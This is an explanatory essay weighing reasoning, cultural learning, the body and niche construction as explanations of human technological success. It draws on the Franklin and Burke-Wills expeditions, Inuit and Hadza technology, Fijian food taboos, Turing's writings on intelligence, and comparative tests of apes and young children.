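# What produced human civilisation: thinking, the body, changes to the environment, or cumulative culture?

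## What the question asks and the main answers to it

A pencil factory buys graphite, clay and wood from suppliers who rely on saws, engines and fuel from other firms. The American writer Leonard Read argued in *I, Pencil* (1958) that no single person knows how to make a pencil. The same is more obviously true of a smartphone, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists among the things that no one person could invent.

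Humans make complex things in enormous numbers, and no other species makes anything comparably complex. People commonly credit this difference to intelligence, which they commonly measure with tests that score a person's or machine's answers to problems posed in words or symbols. But the ability to score well on these tests may not be the ability that produced pencils, cities and physics. Anthropologists, psychologists, biologists and philosophers have proposed four main explanations: that people reason better than other animals, that they learn from one another better, that they have unusual bodies, and that they live in surroundings that earlier people rebuilt. Almost everyone in the debate accepts some part of each, but they disagree about which of them made the difference between humans and other species.

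Much of the debate concerns the spread of humans over the earth, an achievement older than cities. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) write in *The cultural niche* that people left Africa between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago, reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, and by 5,000 years ago lived in virtually every land habitat except Antarctica and some islands. A theory that explains this spread might not explain later achievements such as the steam engine.

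### Reasoning about causes

Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin, could not see how it had produced the human mind. He thought that foragers had no use for a brain capable of philosophy and that natural selection does not produce abilities beyond a species' needs, so he concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution. In *The cognitive niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker replies that foragers needed most of that brain. He defends the cognitive niche hypothesis, the view that humans spread and prospered mainly because they reason about causes and invent solutions. John Tooby and Irven DeVore introduced the term in 1987.

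The argument starts from the fact that, except for fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism, which has evolved defences such as speed, armour or poison. Predators evolve ways around these defences and prey evolve better ones, but each step takes many generations. A person can beat a defence within a lifetime by working out where an animal will run or how to remove a plant's poison, and the animal or plant can respond only by evolving. Pinker thinks people reason this way using "intuitive theories", the informal understanding that people everywhere have of objects and forces, living things and other minds.

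Pinker illustrates his theory with the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by the cloud of insects at its mouth, fan in smoke from burning termite-nest material, and plug the other exits where smoke comes out. On one occasion, after the men had dug several holes without finding the armadillo, one of them pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it while his companions listened at the ground for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the animal at once. Pinker grants that the hunters inherited some of this reasoning and improvised the rest. The hunt illustrates his theory well but is a weak test of it, since the theory's critics would also expect a mixture of inherited and improvised reasoning.

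He argues that reasoning evolved together with grammatical language and cooperation between non-relatives, and that each made the others more valuable. Know-how is what economists call a non-rival good, meaning that people keep it when they share it. Someone who teaches fishing, for example, can still fish.

Science needs further explanation, because early humans on the savannah did not do algebra. Pinker suggests that people extend their ideas of space and force to abstract matters. English speakers say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul and also that a light went from green to red, as if changing state were travelling. People can likewise treat the value of a variable as a position and a cause as a push, so a mind equipped to think about moving objects could learn physics. He adds that this does not come naturally, and that people manage it through schooling and over the course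 of history. His explanation of science therefore also relies on knowledge from earlier generations.

### Learning from others

Boyd and colleagues think this gives individuals too much credit. They defend the cultural niche hypothesis, the view that humans spread and prospered mainly because they learn from one another and accumulate solutions they only partly understand. They argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone what even the simplest foraging life requires, and they point to European explorers such as Sir John Franklin's crews, who starved in the Arctic where Inuit lived well.

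Boyd and colleagues' central claim is that a good design can arise without anyone understanding why it is good. Suppose a young hunter sees that his uncle's bow shoots further than his own. The uncle's bow is thicker, tapers less and has its sinew plaited differently, but only the plaiting matters. The hunter copies all three features. He gains the useful one without knowing which it is, and the other two do little harm. If he copies the shape of one skilled maker's bow and the plaiting of another's, he may end up with a better bow than anyone had before, though nobody has invented anything. Causal understanding, which means knowing enough about why a tool works to predict what a change to it will do, helps people discard the irrelevant features, but Boyd and colleagues think the process can work with very little of it.

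Advocates of the cognitive niche treat social learning (learning by watching, copying or being taught by others) mainly as a way to save effort, since one person can make a discovery and everyone else can easily copy it. Boyd and colleagues reply that a saving of this kind would leave the population no better off, a result that goes back to the anthropologist Alan Rogers in 1988. Let *b* be the benefit of having a behaviour that suits the present environment, and *c* the amount by which the effort of working it out alone reduces that benefit. Someone who learns alone gets *b* − *c*. An imitator avoids that effort but has only a probability *p* of copying something that still suits the environment, and so gets *pb* on average. As imitators become common, more of them copy other imitators, whose information may date from before the environment changed, and *p* falls. Imitation spreads while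 *pb* is greater than *b* − *c* and stops spreading when the two are equal, at which point everyone gets *b* − *c* on average, the same as if nobody had copied.

Copying helps the population only if it also improves what there is to copy. That can happen if people judge for themselves when the evidence is clear and copy when it is not, if each generation starts from the improvements of the last, or if learners choose to learn from the most successful person.

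The kayak keel of West Greenland seems to have come from a mix of reasoning, accident and copying. Hunters there could not fire a gun from a kayak, because the boat veered off course as soon as they put down the paddle. In 1824 a prominent hunter, Jens Reimer, tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which failed. He then fixed a half-submerged board to the stern, imitating a European ship's rudder, but it worked badly. Younger men made poor copies of the board and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. There the boards steadied the boat well enough to shoot from, and fifty years of small changes produced the modern form. Boyd and colleagues tell the story to show the role of accident and copying, but Reimer's trials look like ordinary causal reasoning, and without them the younger men would have had nothing to copy.

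Researchers call the build-up cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that people improve over generations of learning from others, beyond what one person could invent alone. The psychologists Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner (1993), in *Cultural learning*, compared it to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way, because a modification stays in place in the group until someone adds to it. On their account, this requires faithful copying, in which the learner takes in both the method and the aim. An infant who watches an adult open a jar may miss the method, learning only that jars open and getting the lid off in its own way. Another may miss the aim and twist its hands on the lid without pressing. Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2009), in *Ratcheting up the ratchet*, later argued that chimpanzee traditions all stay within what the species could already do.

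Researchers are less sure than they were about how faithful the copying must be. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites experiments in which people cumulatively improved simple tools without copying the steps used to make them, though anyone could work out how these tools were made by looking at the finished object. It also leaves open whether cumulative culture requires causal reasoning or only benefits from it.

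The two hypotheses may not be fully separable either. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning*, a recent study, models what happens when agents of differing mental capacity learn from one another. In the model, agents with very little capacity gave off cues too unreliable to be worth using, and agents with a great deal hardly needed the cues, so social learning took hold only at intermediate capacity. If something like this holds for animals, a species needs a certain amount of individual cleverness before its culture can start to accumulate. That would fit Pinker's view of how the process started and Boyd's view of how it continued.

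### The body and the surroundings

A dolphin that could reason like a human still could not strike a flake from a stone. Embodiment refers to having a body that senses and acts, and to how that body shapes what its owner can learn and do. Pinker gives the body a supporting role. Fossils show that grasping hands and upright walking came before the large brain, and he suggests that having hands free to make and carry things made it worthwhile to imagine ways to change the world. He knew of no survey that had tested whether grasping limbs and intelligence are correlated across species, though he notes that octopuses have many grasping limbs and are intelligent.

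Culture may also have shaped the body. In an interview for Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?*, Henrich says that cooking, which digests food before it is eaten, left humans with small stomachs and short colons, and that tool use favoured dexterous fingers over strength. In his view, culture shaped the body for more than a million years, and it makes little sense to list the two as independent causes.

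The fourth answer, niche construction, generalises that thought. Organisms change their surroundings and so change the conditions in which they and their descendants live. Beavers dam a stream, for example, and later beavers evolve in a pond. According to *An introduction to niche construction theory*, the biologist Richard Lewontin brought the idea to prominence, and John Odling-Smee named it and added the concept of ecological inheritance, in which offspring inherit an altered world as well as genes. In *Niche construction, biological evolution, and cultural change*, Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (2000) applied the idea to people and argued that culture amplifies their capacity to alter the sources of natural selection. Dairy farming is the usual example. Once people kept herds, adults who could digest milk had an advantage, and the genes that let them do so spread.

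In a 2003 book, the three men went further and ranked niche construction as the second major participant in evolution, after natural selection. In their review, *Niche Markets*, Manning and Godfray (2004) described the book as a work of advocacy with bold claims, and biologists still disagree about whether the idea changes evolutionary theory. Pinker accepts that organisms construct their niches but regards the effect on later selection as unremarkable. Both sides can accept that some of what one generation leaves to the next does not have to be learnt, and this matters more for the history of technology than their dispute does. An irrigation channel, for example, waters the crops of people who have never learnt to dig one.

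Paper is a special case because people think with it. Few people can multiply 47 by 36 in their heads. On paper, they start with 7 times 6, which is 42, so they write 2 and carry 4. Then 4 times 6 is 24, and adding the carried 4 makes 28, so the first row is 282. The second row, 47 times 30, is 1,410, and the two rows add up to 1,692. Each step only requires multiplying two digits or adding small numbers, and the rest is written on the page. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers used this kind of case to argue that something outside the head is part of thinking if it does a job we would call thinking had it happened inside. Their best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook to look up what others would remember.

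Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) that a tool for thinking is not part of thinking. A process can depend on an object at every step without the object being part of the process. They added that figures on paper mean something only because people have agreed on their meaning, whereas thoughts need no such agreement. The objection has force as an account of what minds are, but it doesn't change the fact that a person with paper and a notation that took centuries to develop can do sums they couldn't do otherwise. The dispute does affect whether we credit the answer to the person's intelligence or to the person and the notation together.

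### How intelligence came to mean written answers

Most tests credit the result to the person and require written answers. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, trace this habit a long way back. China chose its officials by written examination for centuries. In Europe, by the 1600s, a man's scientific works had come to mean his publications, so Hooke's mechanics and Leibniz's calculus counted, but Hooke's gear-cutting machines and Leibniz's pumps for mines did not. When states formalised school examinations in the nineteenth century, the French and the Germans kept practical and oral parts, while the British relied on writing alone.

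The Northcote-Trevelyan report of 1854, which led to the British civil service examinations, called for merit to replace patronage and for "a proper distinction between mechanical and intellectual labour". Someone could vouch in person for a candidate's character and health, while written papers would measure intellect. Pothos and Widdows illustrate the result with a broken boiler. The person who could describe the fault in writing and order the parts counted as more intelligent than the person who mended it. There was a good reason for the reform, since family connections could secure a post more easily than a good examination paper. But an examination can be a fair way to choose clerks without measuring what makes boilers possible.

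Alan Turing applied the same distinction to machines. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) he proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought it an advantage that the game drew "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". Typing prevents the judge from unfairly marking the machine down for its looks, but it also excludes anything that hands, senses or a workshop might contribute.

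Two years earlier, Turing had taken a wider view in *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), a report he wrote for the National Physical Laboratory and never published. It describes intellectual activity as consisting mainly of search, and discusses evolutionary and cultural search as well as the search a brain conducts. Evolutionary search is among combinations of genes, with survival as the criterion. On cultural search, Turing wrote that an isolated man develops no intellectual power, and that a person has to spend about the first twenty years of life absorbing other people's techniques. He may then make a very few discoveries and pass them on, so the human community as a whole carries out the search for new techniques. This view is close to the cultural niche hypothesis, which was proposed some decades later.

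In the 1948 report, Turing also considers a machine with cameras, microphones, wheels and mechanical hands that would roam the countryside and learn for itself. He thought this the surest method but too slow and costly, and preferred to begin with a brain that had almost no body and worked on games, codes and mathematics. He doubted that it could learn languages, which seemed to him to depend too much on senses and movement. Chatbots that learnt from text have since proved him wrong. The 1950 paper keeps some of the cultural idea in a proposal to build a "child machine" and educate it, but the test is given to one individual after its education is over.

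Pothos and Widdows want a broader standard than typed conversation. They argue that the highest human accomplishments, such as symphonies and scientific theories, required four things besides language: invention, inference, self-awareness and embodiment. By invention they mean learning new skills, imagining, testing guesses and generalising, as Alexander Fleming did when a spoilt culture dish led him to penicillin. Inference organises many small pieces of information into one argument. Scientists need self-awareness to know what they do not yet understand, and a body gives its owner needs and supplies facts to check ideas against. Pothos and Widdows find most of these in many other mammals to some degree. They judged that the chatbots of early 2025 could make inferences but lacked a body and, apparently, awareness.

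The list is a useful corrective to the written examination, but it rests on reflection about famous cases, with no experiment that removes one ingredient to see what happens. It also describes a single agent. Pothos and Widdows say that communities of knowledge, which writing made possible, contributed far more to human success than anything humans inherit biologically, yet their list includes community only through language.

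### Three questions that look like one

Someone who asks what produced an achievement may be asking what it took to create it, what it takes to keep it going, or why one person or group does better at it than another. These questions can have different answers. The first pencils needed someone to notice that graphite marks paper and can be cased in wood. Pencils are still made because there are mines, sawmills and trained workers, and hardly anyone involved needs to invent anything. One factory may make better pencils than its neighbour because it has a careful foreman.

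People can lose a technology without being any less able than those who had it before. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older, more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit, an isolated people of north-west Greenland. According to Boyd and colleagues, the survivors remembered kayaks, fish spears and bows but could not make them. They went without these tools for about forty years, until migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced them around 1862. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population, which had been falling, grew. This is good evidence that keeping a technology going requires living teachers. It is weaker evidence about how the kayak first arose, because a small and hungry group had little to spare for experiments, and forty years is a short time compared with the kayak's history.

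Questions about differences also mislead because they leave out causes that everyone shares. Suppose that what a person achieves equals their reasoning multiplied by their inherited knowledge. In a town where everyone has inherited knowledge of 1,000, a person whose reasoning is 1.2 achieves 20 per cent more than a person whose reasoning is 1.0. Reasoning explains all of the difference between them, and inherited knowledge explains none of it because both have the same amount. Yet if inherited knowledge fell to 1, both would lose 99.9 per cent of what they achieve. When causes multiply like this, it makes no sense to ask what share of the total each one contributed.

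Intelligence test scores predict school results and performance at work among people who mostly share a language, schools and tools. A high correlation there is compatible with almost any view of what made the schools and tools possible. It is easy to confuse the question of why some of these people do better than others with the question of what made their schools and tools possible. Some arguments about superintelligence (a machine far more able than any person) depend on whether evidence about the first question can be used to answer the second.

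Each answer does forbid something, and so can fail:

| Answer | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Newcomers without local teachers solve the problems of a strange habitat; people improve a tool only when they understand it | Able people with time and strong motives fail to reinvent what their neighbours use daily |
| Learning from others | Tools improve along a line of learners who cannot explain them; groups that lose their teachers lose their skills | Individuals on their own regularly work out complex techniques |
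| The body | Species with similar reasoning differ in technology as their limbs differ | Something without hands or senses makes discoveries and puts them to use |
| Changed surroundings | People with the same skills achieve much more where earlier people have built | The same people do as well on bare ground |

Pinker also proposes a genetic test of the cognitive niche hypothesis. If it is right, many genes with particular effects on intelligence, language or sociability should show signs of past natural selection. In 2010 he cited FOXP2, a gene whose mutations impair speech and grammar, as support. That support weakened in 2018, when Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues examined a larger and more varied set of human genomes and found no sign of recent selection on the gene. Even clear evidence of selection would not distinguish the hypotheses well, because Boyd and colleagues also expect selection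 for bigger brains, to store and organise accumulated culture.

Evidence about whether people understand their practices separates the cognitive and cultural niche hypotheses more sharply, since a person who has reasoned out a practice, or learnt the reasoning from someone else, should be able to say why it works. In Fijian villages, pregnant and breastfeeding women avoid certain sea creatures, including the species most likely to carry dangerous toxins. Boyd and colleagues report that the women share the same taboos but explain them quite differently, and that they learn them selectively from prestigious women. This fits the cultural niche hypothesis and is harder to reconcile with the cognitive one. But it shows only that people can continue a practice without understanding it. A woman long ago may have worked out which species made people ill and passed on the taboo without explaining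 it.

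## Explorers who died where local people lived

In the summer of 1845 Sir John Franklin took two Royal Navy ships, HMS *Erebus* and HMS *Terror*, into the Canadian Arctic to complete a sea route from the Atlantic to the Pacific. He was an experienced Arctic traveller with a select crew, an extensive library and food for three years. *Franklin expedition lead exposure*, a 2018 study of the crew's remains, outlines what followed. The expedition entered Lancaster Sound with 128 officers and men, and three died during the first winter. In September 1846 ice trapped the ships off King William Island and held them for nineteen months. In April 1848 the 105 men still alive left the ships and walked south towards the mainland, hoping to reach a Hudson's Bay Company post, but none of them survived.

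The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived in that area for almost a thousand years. Their name for the island's main harbour, Uqsuqtuuq, means "lots of fat". In 1903 the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen arrived there with six companions and stayed for two winters. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds. All seven men left the island alive and went on to make the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

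### What it takes to winter on King William Island

Boyd and colleagues ask readers to imagine being stranded on the island's coast in November. They then describe how the Central Inuit, who include the Netsilik, lived there.

Winter months average between −25 °C and −35 °C, so the first need is warm clothing. Caribou skin insulates better than seal or polar bear skin because its hairs hold air, but the fur is the right thickness only in autumn. The Inuit stretched, scraped and moistened the hides, and stretched them again until they were pliable. They sewed them into bell-shaped parkas, which held in heat and let moisture out when the wearer threw back the hood. They wore three layers of stockings and two of boots. Women sewed with sinew from around the caribou's backbone. Their bone needles made holes narrower than the thread, and a double stitch made the footwear waterproof.

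For shelter, the Inuit cut snow blocks with a serrated bone knife and built a vault about three metres high over a pit. The entrance tunnel lay lower than the room, so that less heat escaped. They hung skins inside the walls, which kept the snow near freezing while the air inside reached 10 to 20 °C. They had no wood to burn, so they got heat and light from a soapstone lamp with a moss wick, fuelled by seal fat. They also needed the lamp to melt sea ice for drinking water.

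To get the fat, a hunter looked for a seal's breathing hole in snow-covered ice, since the snow muffled his footsteps. He opened the hole with the bone end of his harpoon and smelled it to check that a seal still used it. He felt the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler to plan his thrust. He covered most of the hole again and tethered a bit of down over the gap. Then he stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved, and struck with all his weight. The harpoon's head came off inside the seal, attached to a sinew line, and he held the line until the animal tired. A seal keeps several holes, so hunters worked in teams.

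These techniques depend on one another. Nobody can wait for hours at a seal hole without the clothes, and the clothes require caribou. The Inuit shot caribou in late summer and autumn, using short bows strengthened with a web of sinew. The lamp requires seals. Someone who had worked out all but one of these techniques could still die without the last, and anyone who missed the autumn hunt had to wait a year to try again.

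Franklin's men were as intelligent as the Inuit, and they had about two years to learn to survive there, with their lives depending on it. Boyd and colleagues infer that capable adults could not work out in time the survival techniques that the Netsilik had inherited, and conclude that intelligence alone does not explain how humans adapt to new habitats. The word "alone" makes this conclusion easier to defend, but it also means that few people would reject it. Pinker, for example, thinks that people share their discoveries and build on them, so he need not expect a stranded sailor to reinvent Inuit life. The sailors' failure also leaves open whether the Inuit had reasoned out these techniques piece by piece.

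### Burke, Wills and the nardoo plant

The other case that advocates of the cultural niche often use comes from the Australian desert. Late in 1860 Robert O'Hara Burke, William Wills, John King and Charles Gray set out from a depot on Cooper Creek for the north coast. According to Henrich and McElreath's *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, the men packed food for twelve weeks and needed eight to get there. Gray died on the way back. The other three reached the depot in April 1861 and found that the men there had left that morning. They tried to reach a police station at Mount Hopeless, ran short of water and returned to the creek. The Yandruwandha people there were living on fish and on cakes made from a plant called nardoo.

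Philip Clarke describes what happened next, largely from Wills's journal, in a chapter of *The Yarli Project 2* (Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association, 2023). The Yandruwandha fed the explorers until they could eat no more. But the explorers had not seen the early stages of preparing nardoo and did not know which plant it came from. Once they were alone again, Wills went looking for a nardoo tree, but nardoo is a small fern whose hard spore cases people gather from dried mud. King spotted some on 17 May, and the men thought they could now support themselves until help came. They took a pounding stone from an empty shelter and lived mainly on nardoo for about six weeks, growing steadily weaker. On 29 June, close to death, Wills wrote that "starvation on nardoo is by no means very unpleasant", because it satisfied his appetite.

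After Burke and Wills died, King joined a band of local people. The women gave him nardoo, the men sometimes gave him fish, and he shot birds for them. A relief party found him alive on 15 September.

Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys thiamine (vitamin B1). Thiamine deficiency causes beriberi, which weakens the body and damages the nerves. King had nerve damage for the rest of his life. In *Burke and Wills*, the National Museum of Australia attributes the two deaths to malnutrition and says beriberi hastened them.

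Writers disagree about what the explorers did wrong. In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (2016), the philosopher Neil Levy writes that Aboriginal cooks roasted the spore cases before grinding them and the explorers did not. The blog *dispatches from fern frontier* (2006) says the explorers mixed the flour with too little water. Clarke describes the process as pounding, sluicing and baking. He quotes Bancroft, who in 1894 described people in south-west Queensland pounding the cases without roasting them first, kneading the flour with water and baking the dough in ashes. *Burke and Wills and Nardoo*, by the Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens, says that the processing only partly neutralised the enzyme, and that the Yandruwandha also got vitamins from a varied diet.

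King began to eat properly prepared nardoo and a better diet at the same time, so his survival does not show which of the two saved him. Two other members of the expedition, Myles Lyons and Alexander McPherson, also lived on nardoo after getting lost while carrying dispatches to Burke. Their Aboriginal guide, Dick, left them with local people and went for help. They survived for weeks on a little nardoo flour a day, and their rescuers found Lyons baking cakes with it. They had been with people who knew the plant, but they had eaten it for less time than Burke's party and had not just crossed a continent and back. The missed preparation step may therefore matter less than the story usually implies.

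Whatever mistake the explorers made, they had little chance of correcting it by reasoning. Nobody in 1861, including the Yandruwandha, knew about vitamins. People can usually tell from hunger that their diet is failing, but eating nardoo relieved the explorers' hunger.

### Other explanations for the deaths

Franklin's men may have died of something that Arctic skills could not have prevented. *Cannibalism*, a medico-legal overview, lists lead poisoning from soldered tins, botulism and scurvy among the proposed causes. The men's bones, hair and soft tissue contain a lot of lead, but the men could have absorbed much of it before they sailed. Researchers reasoned in a 2018 study that if the voyage had poisoned the crew, the men who lived longest should have had lead more widely spread through their bones. They concluded that the evidence did not support a pivotal role for lead. Arctic skills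 could have prevented scurvy, which the Inuit avoided by eating fresh meat. Cut marks on the bones, and wear from boiling them in pots, show that some of the men ate the dead, so they were certainly short of food.

The size of the crew is a more serious problem for Boyd and colleagues' argument. They call King William Island rich in animals, but they describe the Central Inuit's habitat as unproductive even by Arctic standards. The Inuit lived there in small groups. If one seal feeds a man for a month, Amundsen's party of seven would need a seal about every four days, while 105 men would need three or four every day. Even a hundred skilled Inuit might have struggled if they had all stayed in one place. Amundsen also had a sound ship and came intending to learn from the Inuit, so his success doesn't isolate the effect of their teaching.

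Franklin's men also probably had less time to learn than the dates suggest. While their stores lasted they had little reason to practise hunting seals, and by the time food ran short many were probably weak. Inuit learnt these skills throughout childhood. *Children and innovation* quotes the anthropologist Asen Balikci, who observed that Netsilik children learnt entirely by watching and imitating, without formal teaching. But Amundsen's men learnt enough as adults in two winters, which suggests that having people to learn from matters a great deal even when time is short.

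Another possible explanation is that the explorers were too proud to ask local people for help, but this does little to weaken the main inference, because people who could work out for themselves how to live there would not have needed to ask. In the Maclean's interview *Humans' capacity for culture is the key to our success*, Henrich says that Franklin's men died because Franklin thought the Inuit were ignorant savages and would not consult them. Franklin's attitude can't fully explain the deaths, because he died in June 1847, ten months before his men left the ships. Pride fits Burke better, since he once angrily refused a gift of fish and ordered King to fire his revolver.

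The complaint that advocates of the cultural niche chose cases where people failed is harder to answer. Henrich told Maclean's that he had "a library of these things". *Cultural evolution* (2015), a handbook chapter, adds the case of Alexander Pearce, who escaped from a Tasmanian prison camp in 1822 with seven other men and became notorious for cannibalism. But some castaways did well. In 1743 four Russian hunters were stranded on Edgeøya, an uninhabited island in Svalbard, and three of them were still alive when a ship came six years later. Pierre Louis Le Roy, who interviewed two of the survivors, reported that they made spears from driftwood and scraps of iron, killed a polar bear, strung a bow with its tendons and lived largely on reindeer.

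The Russians reasoned well, but they also came from the White Sea coast, where people knew how to hunt in the north and ward off scurvy, and they lived in a hut that earlier visitors had built. To measure how much local help matters, someone would have to compare all stranded parties, successful or not, with and without help, allowing for their numbers, health and equipment. Boyd and colleagues instead offer examples, which establish that ability and a strong motive are often not enough, but don't show how often.

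### Did anyone reason it out?

The first people to enter the Arctic had no local teachers either. They or their descendants must have developed the clothes, lamps and harpoons themselves, whether by reasoning, luck or copying whoever did best.

Henrich's main example of a technique that reasoning could spoil is the processing of bitter manioc, a South American root crop that contains cyanide. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, separate the solids from the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, so a woman who experimented might conclude that most of the work was unnecessary. But as *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* explains, cyanide does serious harm over the long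 term in amounts too small to taste. Her family could fall ill years later, and she would have no obvious reason to blame the shortcut. Nautilus' *The Secret of Our Evolutionary Success Is Faith* summarises Henrich's view as the claim that faith, rather than reason, kept our ancestors alive.

This argument is strongest against the idea that a single cook worked out the recipe by taste. Villagers could also have compared families over many years and noticed that those who took shortcuts were sicker. That would still be causal reasoning, though slow and spread across many people. The finished recipe looks the same whichever way it arose.

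Researchers have collected more data on the Fijian taboos. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, studied three villages on Yasawa Island, where 58 per cent of a random sample of 60 adults reported at least one episode of fish poisoning. They asked mothers about 17 foods. More than 87 per cent said that pregnant women must avoid each of the five most toxic kinds: moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle. No other food came close. They then took reproductive histories from 75 women, covering 269 pregnancies:

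| Period of adult life | Chance of fish poisoning per year |
|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 7.0% |
| Whole of pregnancy | 4.3% |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 4.8% |
| Breastfeeding | 2.7% |

Henrich and Henrich report reductions of 30 per cent for pregnancy and 60 per cent for breastfeeding. The pregnancy figure matches the last 28 weeks, which they separated out because many women avoid all fish during early pregnancy sickness. These rates are based on few poisonings. The women had been pregnant for an average of 2.7 years each, or about 200 years in total. A rate of 4.3 per cent gives roughly nine poisonings in that time, compared with about fourteen at the ordinary rate. The women were also recalling events from years before. Nearly all of them kept the main taboos, so there was no good comparison group. Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that something else about pregnancy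 may have protected the women.

Of 44 women who explained how they had learnt the taboos, fewer than 5 per cent mentioned their own experience. Most named a mother, grandmother or mother-in-law, and almost a quarter named the respected "wise women" of the village. But the women may still have had their own reasons for following the taboos. In *Local and Traditional Ecological Knowledge of Fish Poisoning in Fiji*, Fijians describe which fish are dangerous, on which reefs and in which season. Someone who has fallen ill after eating moray eel has a good reason to avoid it while pregnant, even if she knows nothing about the toxin. *Food taboos* suggests that taboos elsewhere may have started with such experiences.

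Copying can also preserve taboos that do no good. Pregnant women in the Eastern Cape of South Africa avoid fish, potatoes and peaches, among other foods, but *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* reports no established link between these foods and the harms the women fear. In Fiji some women also avoided freshwater eels, which are not toxic. Henrich and Henrich think that these women had received unclear advice and reasoned from the eels' resemblance to morays. If so, they used causal reasoning and reached the wrong answer.

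The bow is a better test of understanding, because engineers know how it works. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood studied the Hadza, foragers in northern Tanzania, where more than 95 per cent of Hadza men own a bow. Harris and Wood lived with Hadza hunters for several months and interviewed 64 skilled bowmakers aged 15 to 77 from five camps. One question, given in Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), was whether the arrow would travel faster, slower or at the same speed if the string sat further from the inside of the bow. Harris and his colleagues compared the answers with engineering research and found that the men understood some of the trade-offs in bow design but not others. Older men showed no sign of understanding more than younger ones, and no individuals stood out as experts.

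The result shows that people can make and pass on a very good bow with only partial causal understanding. It is weaker evidence about how the bow improved, since these men had inherited a finished design. A man who has always strung his bow much as his father did has had little chance to learn what happens when he strings it differently. Interviews may also miss tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people cannot fully put into words. Harris does not treat the two niche hypotheses as mutually exclusive, and says that some parts of the bow and arrow seem to depend more on causal knowledge than others.

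Gärdenfors and Lombard (2018), in *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies*, put more weight on reasoning. They distinguish seven grades of causal thinking and argue that bows and poisoned arrows require advanced ones. But they analysed the technology and did not test the people who use it. The Hadza interviews suggest that a hunter can use a technology well without understanding everything that, on such an analysis, its inventor would have needed to understand.

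Tracking is a stronger case for reasoning. Louis Liebenberg, who worked with hunters in the Kalahari, argued in *The Art of Tracking* (1990) that they form and test hypotheses much as scientists do. A trail often disappears on hard ground. The tracker then uses the signs he has seen, and what he knows about the animal and the country, to guess what the animal was doing and where it was going. He walks to where he expects to find the next signs, and if they are not there, he revises his guess. Liebenberg calls this speculative tracking, to distinguish it from following clear prints.

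A tracker also relies on inherited knowledge of animals, but he has to work out for himself where today's antelope has gone. He finds out within hours whether he guessed correctly. A cook who shortens the manioc recipe may not find out for years whether that was a mistake, and Wills felt well fed while he was starving. Liebenberg and Henrich could therefore both be right about their own examples. People can reason well when their mistakes show up quickly, and depend more on inherited practice when their mistakes do not.

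## Apes and young children given the same tests

Franklin's sailors and the Netsilik were all human, so comparing them cannot show how human minds differ from those of other animals, but comparing children with apes might. The human brain is about three times the size of a great ape's, and researchers disagree about what the extra tissue is for. The general intelligence hypothesis is that a bigger brain remembers, learns and infers better in every subject, so a child should beat an ape by a similar margin at everything. The cultural intelligence hypothesis is that small children are special mainly in how they communicate with people and learn from them, and that they use these skills to acquire most of the other abilities that distinguish human adults. If so, a child who has not yet been to school should be well ahead of an ape socially and about level with it in dealing with objects.

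In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year. Each subject spent three to five hours on the tasks, spread over several days.

Ten tasks dealt with the physical world. In one, the subject had to use the noise a reward made to work out where it was hidden, and in another, use a stick to pull in a reward that was out of reach. The other six tasks were social. For example, an experimenter showed how to solve a simple but not obvious problem, and the subject then had a turn. The "theory of mind" tasks tested whether subjects followed another person's gaze and understood what someone was trying and failing to do.

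| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as well as either ape species on the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis and no support for the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence.

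The contrast between the physical and social scores depends partly on two tasks. Children did better than chimpanzees on three of the four causality tasks, but only 23 per cent of them got the reward with the stick, compared with 74 per cent of the chimpanzees, and this brought the two groups level. Each subject tried the stick task once, yet it counted for as much as a task with fifteen trials. The social-learning task had three trials and made up a third of the social score. Without these two tasks, the children would lead the chimpanzees by about 5 points on the physical side and 20 on the social side, a much smaller contrast than 0 against 38.

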